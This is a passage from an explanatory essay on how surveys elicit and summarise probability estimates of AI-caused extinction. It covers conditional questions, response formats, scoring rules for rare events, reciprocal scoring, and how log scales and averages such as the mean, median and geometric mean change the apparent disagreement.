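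The difference matters because a predicted share of 23% fits different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

### What people will do to prevent it

When someone says that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the number includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. Let *a* be the probability that governments take strong action, *d*₁ the risk if they do and *d*₀ the risk if they don't. The overall probability is

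*P* = *a* *d*₁ + (1 − *a*) *d*₀.

Suppose Anna thinks governments are 90% likely to take strong action, which would reduce the risk from 80% to 5%. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. Ben thinks the risk is 12.5% whatever governments do. A poll would record the same answer for both, although only Anna thinks government action would help. If they learned that governments had decided to do nothing, Anna's answer would rise to 80% and Ben's would stay the same.

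Publishing Anna's 12.5% could even mislead a government into seeing a fairly low risk and deciding that strong action is unnecessary, when the figure is low only because Anna expects that action.

Pollsters can deal with this by stating a condition, as Kestin and Soares did when they told people to assume "largely unimpeded" development. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends asking for at least two probabilities of doom, one assuming that developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one taking everything into account. The first depends mostly on how hard the technical problem is, while the second also depends on how competently people will handle it.

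A reader of the post objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, because those will have changed by then. The first number could therefore greatly overstate the risk. The reader also expected people to quote it as a forecast of what will happen. This seems likely, since a condition is easy to drop from a headline. Even so, publishing both numbers lets careful readers see how much of the risk depends on what people do.

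### Yudkowsky's objection to "p(doom)"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, wants people to stop exchanging figures for "p(doom)". He gives five reasons, which the same post quotes in full. First, the figures lack a condition, and he thinks a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do. He also argues that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works, that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it, and that most people have no training in giving calibrated probabilities. Finally, he thinks the number mainly serves as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign.

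The graduates' median fell by a factor of 750,000 between two surveys, which is good evidence for his point about training. An anonymous poll should reduce, but can't remove, the pressure to give an answer that suits one's social group. His point that people can give the same number with different ideas in mind applies to any poll that asks only for a probability.

Yudkowsky would prefer to ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several readers found this no clearer. One asked whose policy he meant, since the answer could be an international treaty, a national regulation or a change of practice at the leading AI companies. Another pointed out that no policy removes the risk completely, so people need to know whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero, which brings back the probabilities the question was meant to avoid.

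One reader thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate. Another argued that rough numbers are clearer than words and make it possible to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. A third replied that a number is only a summary and conveys very little about the thinking behind it.

People who are unsure of a probability can still give useful information by answering with a range. The post's author suggests that most people should say "somewhere between X and Y", which is more honest than a single figure and easier to compare than "unlikely". If one person says 1–5% and another says 60–90% for the same event under the same condition, they clearly disagree, even if neither could defend an exact number.

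Pollsters could also combine Yudkowsky's question with the usual one by naming a specific policy, such as an international halt to training more powerful models, and asking for the probability of extinction with and without it. A respondent who answers 10% with the policy and 30% without it thinks the policy would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The pollster couldn't learn this from a single probability or the name of a preferred policy.

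## Which formats are more accurate when the truth is known?

Researchers can check the accuracy of estimates for more ordinary rare events, unlike estimates of extinction risk. Official statistics show roughly how many people die each year of measles, botulism or lightning, so a researcher can ask different groups about the same causes of death in different formats and see which group comes closest. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of asking people for the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge.

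### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

The choice of score can determine which format appears more accurate. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster says 0.01%, which is exactly right, and another says 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is higher by the square of the difference between 1% and 0.01%, or about 0.0001. Saying 51% for a fair coin toss raises the expected score by about the same amount, though few people would call that a serious mistake.

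A logarithmic scoring rule separates the two forecasters much more clearly. Its penalty for a forecast of *f* is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. The table adds a third forecaster, whose forecast is a hundred times too low.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic penalty | Orders of magnitude from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00020 | 0.0105 | 2 |
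| 0.01% (correct) | 0.00010 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00010 | 0.0014 | 2 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the 1% forecast has ten times the expected penalty of the correct one. But both rules penalise forecasts that are too low less than forecasts that are too high by the same factor. The hundredfold overestimate adds 10,000 times as much squared error as the hundredfold underestimate, and about 26 times as much logarithmic penalty. A format that lowers every answer could therefore get the best score on a test made up of rare events, even if it lowers them far too much.

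Researchers who know how often an event happens can instead count how many orders of magnitude each answer is from the truth. This treats both hundredfold mistakes alike, but it can't score an answer of zero. Squaring the distances also rewards uncertain people for giving halfway answers that are lower than their real beliefs, which a logarithmic slider may also encourage.

If researchers know only whether each event happened, they need many events to tell which of two small probabilities is more accurate. Suppose 300 events each have a 1 in 10,000 chance and none of them happens. That result favours a forecaster who said 0.01% over one who said 1% by about twenty to one. Telling 0.01% from 0.0001% equally well would take roughly 8,000 events. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters won't make fine distinctions between tiny probabilities unless the scoring rule gives them a reason to.

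### How well people know what kills them

The best-known study of such knowledge, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), covered 41 causes of death. They ranged from poisoning by vitamins, which killed about one American a year, to heart disease, which killed more than 700,000, and "all disease". In one experiment, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. The researchers told 40 of them, as a guide, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

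People tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed 15 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues trace some of these errors to how memorable or easily imagined a cause of death is. In another experiment, they explained these biases and asked people to avoid them, but this didn't help.

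The overestimates are consistent with the suspicion that people's percentages for extinction are too high. But guessing alone can produce this pattern, because a person who doesn't know which causes are more common will give all of them middling numbers, which are too high for rare causes and too low for common ones.

The experiment was also an early test of reference events, since each of the two groups had seen a different true figure about a cause of death. The groups' average estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, so they ranked the causes in almost the same order. But the group that had seen the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because of anchoring.

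### Four ways to ask how deadly a disease is

Lichtenstein and colleagues asked for numbers of deaths, so nobody had to write a probability such as 1 in 200 million. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked 158 people what share of the people who have a condition in a given year die of it, for 20 conditions. Each of four groups answered in a different format, and the researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 cases. The last two columns show the median factor by which a group's average estimates were too high or too low.

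| What people estimated | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attacks | Error, 11 least deadly conditions | Error, 9 deadliest conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 cases | 393 | 487 | 13,011 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Number of deaths, given the number of cases | 6 | 101 | 3,666 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 52 | 131 | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Number of survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
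| Official statistics | 6 | 800 | 16,250 | – | – |

For diabetes, the estimates ranged from 15 times too low to seven times too high. A researcher who used only one format could have concluded that the public badly underestimates or badly overestimates the disease, depending on the format.

Asking for survivors per death is very close to the 1-in-X format, since someone who thinks a disease kills 1 in 1,000 patients would answer 999. The survivors question produced by far the lowest estimates for the deadliest conditions, understating the fatality rate of heart attacks by a factor of 124. But for the 11 conditions that killed fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, it was slightly more accurate than asking for deaths per 100,000.

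Individual answers were less accurate than the averages. When people estimated survivors per death, a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 33, compared with 10 to 13 in the other groups. People who used this format also agreed less about which conditions were deadliest, and five of the 40 were excluded because they wrote percentages. The developers of the magnifier scale had similar trouble with 1-in-X answers.

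The ranking of the conditions was much more stable than the estimates. The average rankings of any two groups correlated at 0.72 or higher, and each group's ranking correlated with the official one at 0.82 or higher. Fischhoff and MacGregor conclude that people have "an articulated core of beliefs" about which conditions are deadlier. Similarly, the graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave estimates for extinction from AI and from all causes that fell sharply but stayed in a similar ratio.

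It isn't clear why the formats had such different effects. The two groups that estimated survivors gave the highest and the lowest figures, so the differences can't all be due to thoughts of survivors making a disease seem less deadly. A reluctance to write large numbers can't explain everything either, because people who estimated survivors per death often wrote numbers that were too large. The group that estimated the number of deaths did best overall, but the comparison wasn't entirely equal because the researchers had told that group how many people had each condition.

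A second experiment suggests that people can learn to use an unfamiliar format. After people had made estimates for ten conditions, Fischhoff and MacGregor told them the correct answers, then unexpectedly asked them to recall those answers about an hour later. The median error in the survivors-per-death group fell from a factor of 10.5 to 2.6, about as small as in the other groups. A pollster who wants to use 1-in-X could therefore let respondents practise on known risks first, though remembering a correct answer is easier than estimating a new one.

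### Numbers, lines and words

People who misjudge the probability of diabetes may not know it, or may know it and express it badly. Haase, Frank Renkewitz and Cornelia Betsch (2013) tried to separate these explanations by first teaching 373 students how often made-up medicines caused side effects. They randomly assigned each student to one of five formats. Haase describes the experiment in *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk* (2017).

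The students first watched 100 cases flash up one after another for each of four medicines, and read each result aloud so that they couldn't count. They then saw the same probabilities as pictures of 100 coloured elements. For each student, the researchers calculated sensitivity, their term for the correlation between the four true probabilities and the four answers. The table shows the medians.

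| Format | After 100 separate cases | After a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Seven options from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Unmarked line | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| "__ out of __ cases" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Percentage | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The two formats in which people wrote numbers also generally came closest to the true values. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that a line worked slightly better than a box, but their respondents had to judge their own health risks, while these students only had to report exact proportions they had just seen.

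The advantage of numbers shrank when the students had a less exact impression to report. Some judged medicines with side effects in 42% to 60% of cases, which were harder to keep track of than rarer ones. When these students watched the cases one by one, only percentages and the seven verbal options differed significantly from each other. In a follow-up experiment that made the impressions much vaguer, percentages were no more sensitive than the verbal options.

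Haase still advises against the verbal options for measuring probability, because what people meant by them changed when their impressions were vague. Percentages kept a consistent meaning, although people with vague impressions gave percentages closer to the middle. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* is more favourable to rating scales. It found two seven-point scales just as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100, but people can give the same wrong answer every time on a reliable scale.

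The lowest probability in Haase's main experiment was 2%, so the experiment can't show which format best separates 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10 million. Students gave similar probabilities for mild and severe side effects, which suggests that severity doesn't always distort the answers. But they rated the severe side effects only about one point worse on a seven-point scale, and the difference between fatigue and the end of humanity is much larger.

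### An unfinished test of small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to study small probabilities directly. An employee commenting in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* called the subject "very little studied" and said a project to change that was under way.

In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. He said some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of low-probability events than others, but didn't say which. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. He said they also didn't yet know whether people do better when they answer quickly or after thinking hard. Searches found no published results from the experiment.

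His remark is therefore a good reason to expect the format to affect accuracy, but not a reason to prefer any particular format, such as 1-in-X or reference events. When results are available, readers should check how the researchers scored underestimates and whether the format that scored best also did well on middling probabilities.

### Probability questions and quantile questions

A pollster can also ask about a quantity instead of an event. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, reports a 2024 study in which 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In the probability format, people divided 100% among ranges, such as 85 to 90 roubles. In the quantile format, the percentages were fixed and people supplied the values. For example, they named a rate that they thought had a 5% chance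 of being above the true rate, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

People's accuracy was much more consistent from survey to survey in the quantile format than in the probability format. Individual accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys had a correlation of 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Scores from three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in the first and last scores for quantiles and 17% for probabilities.

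Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, so these figures don't show that quantile forecasts were closer to the truth. Consistent scores mainly help identify good forecasters, so quantile questions would probably be better for a pollster who wanted to give more weight to respondents with a good record. Some people misunderstood the quantile format, though, and gave values that went down as the percentages went up, or that rose and then fell.

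Quantiles are harder to use in a question about catastrophe. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it has no 5% or 95% value. A pollster could ask how many deaths AI will cause by 2100, but someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction might truthfully answer "fewer than a million" at every percentage used in this study. The question would need to ask for the 99% and 99.9% values, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether people can give those.

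### From lightning deaths to human extinction

Rodriguez asked Karger whether known risks such as lightning are too different from unresolvable ones such as nuclear war. He replied that before they spoke, she hadn't known the chance of being killed by lightning either, so the two tasks may feel similar to the person answering. But he accepted that lightning deaths have a base rate (a frequency in past data) while extinction by AI doesn't, and that it is hard to know what carries over between them.

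Some lessons probably carry over to extinction. If people type 1% because they think a percentage box needs a whole number, they will do so for both lightning and extinction, and a format that solves the problem for lightning should help for extinction too. Other formats work by helping people recall or compare real cases, as when Rodriguez improved her estimate of deaths from stings by comparing stings with lightning. These are less likely to help with extinction, because nobody can recall one.

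There is some evidence that people's judgments get worse when they have less experience to draw on. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students which of two causes of death was more common and by what factor, and asked other students the same about words and occupations. The correlation between judged and true ratios, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.90 for words, 0.81 for occupations and 0.69 for causes of death. They suggest this may be because people see words constantly, meet people with various jobs less often and rarely encounter death. If so, judgments about extinction should be even worse. Haase's results suggest that a more precise format won't help people who have only a vague impression.

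A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether extinction is a rare event. Estimating survivors per death worked tolerably for influenza, which rarely kills, but terribly for heart attacks, which often do. If the chance that AI causes extinction is 1 in a million, a format that lowers people's answers will probably bring them closer to the truth, but if the chance is 10%, the same format could turn a roughly correct answer into one that is thousands of times too low. A format should therefore do well on both common and rare events before pollsters use it to ask about extinction.

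Karger suggested working up from easy cases to hard ones. For example, researchers could ask for the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. Past data would still be relevant, but respondents would also have to consider how technology might change the risk.

Forecasts of slow political change are closer still to questions about catastrophe. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders changed within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This suggests that people can know something useful about some kinds of rare events decades ahead. But the researchers chose events that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years,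 and they acknowledge that their probability scale was flawed. They also didn't compare formats, and a comparison started now wouldn't have 25-year results until about 2050.

Researchers can test some answers for consistency without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. A pollster could ask for both the yearly risk and the risk over a century in several formats, and see which produces the fewest contradictions. A format that produces many contradictions is clearly working badly, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

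### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 until then. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about an event decades away.

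In theory, if the teams can't communicate, each should expect the other to study the question and give its best estimate, and the best way to predict that estimate is to study the question too. For this to work, the organiser has to prevent collusion and discourage teams from settling on an easy number without doing any work. It also matters whose answer people are asked to predict. Karger told Rodriguez that someone asked to predict a random New Yorker's answer might just say 50%.

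Karger and his co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. One group of 500 had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and a third, the reciprocal scoring group, earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unrewarded group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. But superforecasters' answers were probably a good guide to the truth on these questions, and nobody has shown that they are on questions about extinction.

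Suppose two teams of people like the surveyed graduates answer in percentages, and each correctly predicts that the other will say 5%. They then answer in a 1-in-X format with reference events, and each correctly predicts that the other will say 1 in 15 million. Reciprocal scoring would give both formats a perfect score, although at least one of the answers must be badly wrong.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that different groups can make similar mistakes. They gave the same pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered especially well informed. Only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more Americans than accidents did. Across all the pairs, the two groups' errors correlated at 0.90, after allowing for the general tendency to underestimate large ratios. A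 student paid to predict the League's answers could therefore have done well by giving their own mistaken answers.

Reciprocal scoring can discourage people from sharing what they know. A forecaster who has private evidence that the risk is 20%, but expects the other team to say 3%, should say 3% to earn the reward. In the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to give their own beliefs and to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. Its report relied mainly on the participants' own beliefs.

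Karger and colleagues recommend trusting such scores only if they reduce random variation or bias in the forecasts, or help predict outcomes that researchers can check. A pollster could check each response format by having teams use it to estimate deaths from lightning and heart attacks as well as the risk of extinction. If the teams predicted each other's estimates well but were far from the official statistics on deaths, the pollster would know not to take their agreement about extinction as a sign of accuracy.

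## How the scale changes the disagreement a poll appears to show

Suppose five people give the chance of human extinction as 1 in 10 million, 1 in 10,000, 1%, 5% and 50%. On a chart with a linear axis, the four lowest answers sit within 5 percentage points of one another, and the person who said 50% looks like an outlier. On a logarithmic axis, the five answers spread over nearly seven orders of magnitude. The widest gap is between the two lowest answers, so the person who said 1 in 10 million looks like the outlier. A journalist could fairly describe the first chart as showing near-consensus and the second as showing deep division.

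### Three averages of the same answers

The mean of the five answers is 11.2%, and one person's answer accounts for 10 of those 11.2 percentage points. The median is 1%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is about 0.12%. The mean is 93 times the geometric mean.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which different ways of combining two probabilities are correct. Averaging is correct if one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. The mean of 11.2% is therefore right for someone who thinks exactly one of the five people has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person.

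The median suits a reader who wants to know what the middle respondent believes. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers, so the median is the same on a linear or logarithmic scale. The exception is when the number of answers is even, because analysts usually average the middle two, and then the scale matters a little. The median doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it, so it would still be 1% if the highest answer rose to 99% or the lowest fell to 1 in 10 trillion.

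The geometric mean gives the average order of magnitude, but it needs a correction before it can serve as a probability. The geometric means of the five people's probabilities are 0.12% for extinction and 86% for survival, which don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them so that they do gives 0.14% for extinction. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this corrected version as an ordinary average of the forecasters' log-odds.

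An average of log-odds is exactly right only under rather peculiar conditions. Tammet and colleagues describe one case in which two people have independent evidence and both exaggerate it, reporting odds of 16 to 1 when each person's evidence supports 4 to 1. If they didn't exaggerate, the mean, median and geometric mean would all be wrong. For example, two people who started from even odds and each reached 1% on independent evidence should together conclude about 1 in 10,000, but all three averages give 1%. Such independence is probably uncommon in AI polls, where many respondents have read the same arguments.

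The geometric mean of odds has done slightly better than the median and the mean on questions with known answers. A forum user compared the three methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, without weighting forecasters. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. However, the analysis covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, and Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate how often events would happen, which favours methods that produce lower numbers. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved short-run accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. These results don't show which method works best for forecasts of extinction.

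People also say "average" without specifying whether it is a mean or a median. The Manifold prediction-market question *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* gave the current figure as around 5–10%. That matches the medians in the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose means were two to three times as high. The Manifold answer was to be the mean of all the year's surveys, weighted by sample size, but the rules didn't specify whether to use each survey's mean or median.

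### What a single zero does

If the most sceptical of the five people types 0 instead of 1 in 10 million, an analyst can keep the zero or drop it.

| Summary | Original answers | Zero kept | Zero dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.12% | 0 | 1.3% |

Keeping the zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people believe, and would do so even in a poll of a thousand people. Dropping the zero removes the most sceptical respondent, which makes the geometric mean ten times higher than it was originally.

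*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from AI language models, adopts the convention that a forecast of 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless another forecast is 1, in which case the result is 50%. The paper applies this to every method of combining forecasts, even the mean. The convention makes little sense for a catastrophe poll, because a single respondent who typed 0 to mean "very unlikely" would overrule everyone else. Tammet and colleagues note that the formula for averaging two log-odds gives 0/0 when one report is 0 and the other is 1, so the 50% comes from the convention.

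### The tournament forecasts on two charts

Real answers from the 2022 tournament show the same contrast. On a linear chart of 88 superforecasters' probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100, about half the forecasts clump next to zero, below the median of 0.38%. A blogger replotted the raw data on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which showed that the forecasters in the clump disagreed by many orders of magnitude. The highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

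The scale also affects which group looks more united. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers run from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, so the experts look far more divided than the superforecasters on a linear chart. On the logarithmic chart, that range covers only three orders of magnitude, so most of the experts look closer together than the superforecasters do. Two experts gave much lower answers, which makes the overall spread of the two groups similar on the logarithmic chart.

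Even the direction of a trend can depend on the scale. The table compares the two groups' median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by each of three dates.

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

The gap between the groups' estimates is larger for the distant future than for the next few years when measured in percentage points, but much smaller when measured as a ratio. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one could misunderstand what the groups disagree about.

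Some forecasters had answered exactly zero. The blogger plotted those answers as 1 in a quadrillion, warning that the forecasters might have given a much higher or lower number if forced to choose. The blogger included the zeros in the median and the range of the middle half of answers but left them out of the standard deviation, acknowledging that this might understate the spread.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) analysed 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by superforecasters and other participants in the same tournament. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo left all seven out of the averages, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. But he also supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If so, leaving out their forecasts removed some of the most sceptical answers and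 made the group look more worried.

How zeros are treated affects the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Grilo converted each forecast to an annual risk, and the geometric mean of the 156 forecasts above zero was 0.0055% a year. If he had included the seven zeros, which were only 4% of the forecasts, and counted each as 1 in a quadrillion over the whole period, as the blogger did, the geometric mean would have been about 0.0016%, or 3.5 times lower. The arithmetic mean would have fallen by about 4%.

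Even without the zeros, Grilo's mean annual risk was 22 times the geometric mean. Forecasters differed from each other by far more, with the 95th percentile 489,000 times the 5th. Those percentiles correspond to risks of about 37% and 1 in a million over the whole period. Grilo reasonably concludes that whose forecast one believes matters much more than which average one chooses. Still, a factor of 22 is larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100, so comparing one group's mean with the other's geometric mean could create or hide a disagreement of that size.

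### Two camps or one broad group?

The 2025 LessWrong post *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* argues that a four-option poll about AI-caused extinction showed two camps, because most answers fell in the options at the two ends. It reasons that if people disagreed only slightly about various probabilities, their answers would follow a normal distribution, a bell curve with one peak. The two peaks therefore suggested that people were using fundamentally different methods.

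A commenter replied that the response options could have produced the peaks. On a log-odds scale, the two middle options covered limited ranges, but the end options were unbounded. The lowest, 0–1%, included 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and everything below. If opinions varied widely, many answers would fall in the end options even if there was only one group. The commenter thought the results were consistent with normally distributed log-odds, with a mean of about −2.5 (a probability of 8%) and a standard deviation of about 5.

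One can check this by calculating what share of the curve falls into each option. A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, which is 0.42 standard deviations below the mean, so 34% of the curve lies below 1%. 99% is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so 8% of the curve lies above it. The commenter named only the lowest range, and the shares for the other options depend on where they began and ended, so the table shows two possible lists of options.

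| Boundaries between options | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 50% and 99% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 8% |
| 1%, 10% and 50% | 34% | 19% | 17% | 31% |

With the second list, the poll would seem to show two camps even though the answers came from a single bell curve. With the first list, the curve can't produce a peak at the highest option. The commenter's explanation could therefore work if the highest option began well below 99%, but not if it began at 99%. (The shares for the second list add up to 101% because of rounding.)

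Even a good fit would be weak evidence for a single group. The four shares have to add up to 100%, so only three can vary independently, and the commenter could adjust both the mean and the standard deviation to match them. That leaves one share to test the curve. A poll with ten options would be much more informative.

The commenter is right that the writer had no good reason to expect a bell curve on a linear scale. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, and one person gives each a 60% chance while another gives each a 30% chance. Multiplying the five chances gives 7.8% for the first person and 0.24% for the second, so a twofold disagreement about each step becomes a 32-fold disagreement about extinction. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so many small disagreements should produce something closer to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

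But the writer could still be right about the two camps. One of the seven routes to extinction in the post is gradual replacement, in which people merge with machines or upload themselves. The writer considers this virtually certain if it counts as extinction and gives it 0% if it doesn't. Two people with identical expectations could therefore choose opposite ends of the list because they define extinction differently, and that would produce two real groups on any scale. A pollster could check for this by asking respondents which outcomes they counted as extinction.

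Calling the respondents "one group" also doesn't mean that they agree. About two-thirds of the commenter's curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean, a range from about 1 in 1,800 to 92%. One standard deviation is about seven bits of evidence, or a factor of 148 in the odds, which is more than the "few bits" the commenter described. People that far apart would probably want very different policies, whether or not the distribution has one peak.

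### Which differences matter

Log-odds suit arguments about evidence, but they are less natural for comparing expected deaths. Raising the chance of extinction from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 adds about 800,000 expected deaths, while raising it from 5% to 50% adds 3.6 billion. On a logarithmic chart, the first increase looks three times as large as the second.

Neither axis is right for every purpose. A yes-or-no decision depends on which side of a threshold people's estimates fall. If a halt to AI development is justified only when the risk is above 2%, the people who answered 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 should both oppose it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. If a minor precaution is justified at any risk above 1 in 100,000, they should disagree about whether to take it.

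Many polls offer answer ranges too wide to show disagreement about small probabilities. Someone on Manifold described an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at a 2023 machine-learning conference. The poll offered ranges of about 20 percentage points, and using the middle of each range gave a mean of 32%. About half the respondents had chosen 0–20%, and the person suspected that most of them believed something near zero. If all of them did, the mean would fall only to about 27%, but the geometric mean could fall much further, depending on how close to zero their beliefs were.

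Much of the spread among tiny probabilities is probably noise. On a logarithmic chart, typing one extra zero moves an answer as far as the distance from 1% to 10%, and few people have any experience that would help them choose between 0.0001% and 0.00001%. The college graduates' answers changed so much between formats that even a very large gap between two members of the public does not necessarily mean they believe different things.

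On the other hand, Karger and colleagues report that the tournament participants' estimates changed little over four months of discussion. This suggests that participants had stable opinions about whether the risk is high or low, but it doesn't show that anyone could distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 10 million.

Asking the same people twice can help separate stable differences from noise. Answers on the magnifier scale had a correlation of 0.55 over two weeks. If the same were true of log-odds answers about extinction, and the rest of the variation were random, stable differences would account for 55% of the variance. Removing the noise would then shrink the standard deviation by only about a quarter, because it is the square root of the variance. The commenter's standard deviation of 5 would fall to 3.7, and the middle two-thirds of the group would still range from 0.2%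 to 77%.

That calculation uses a correlation from questions about colds and sextuplets, and answers about extinction may well be less stable. People can also repeat a number from habit without having a reason to prefer it to one ten times smaller. A pollster could test for this by asking respondents which precautions are worth their cost. If people who answer 1 in 10 million and people who answer 1 in 10,000 make the same choices even about cheap precautions, the difference between their answers probably means very little.
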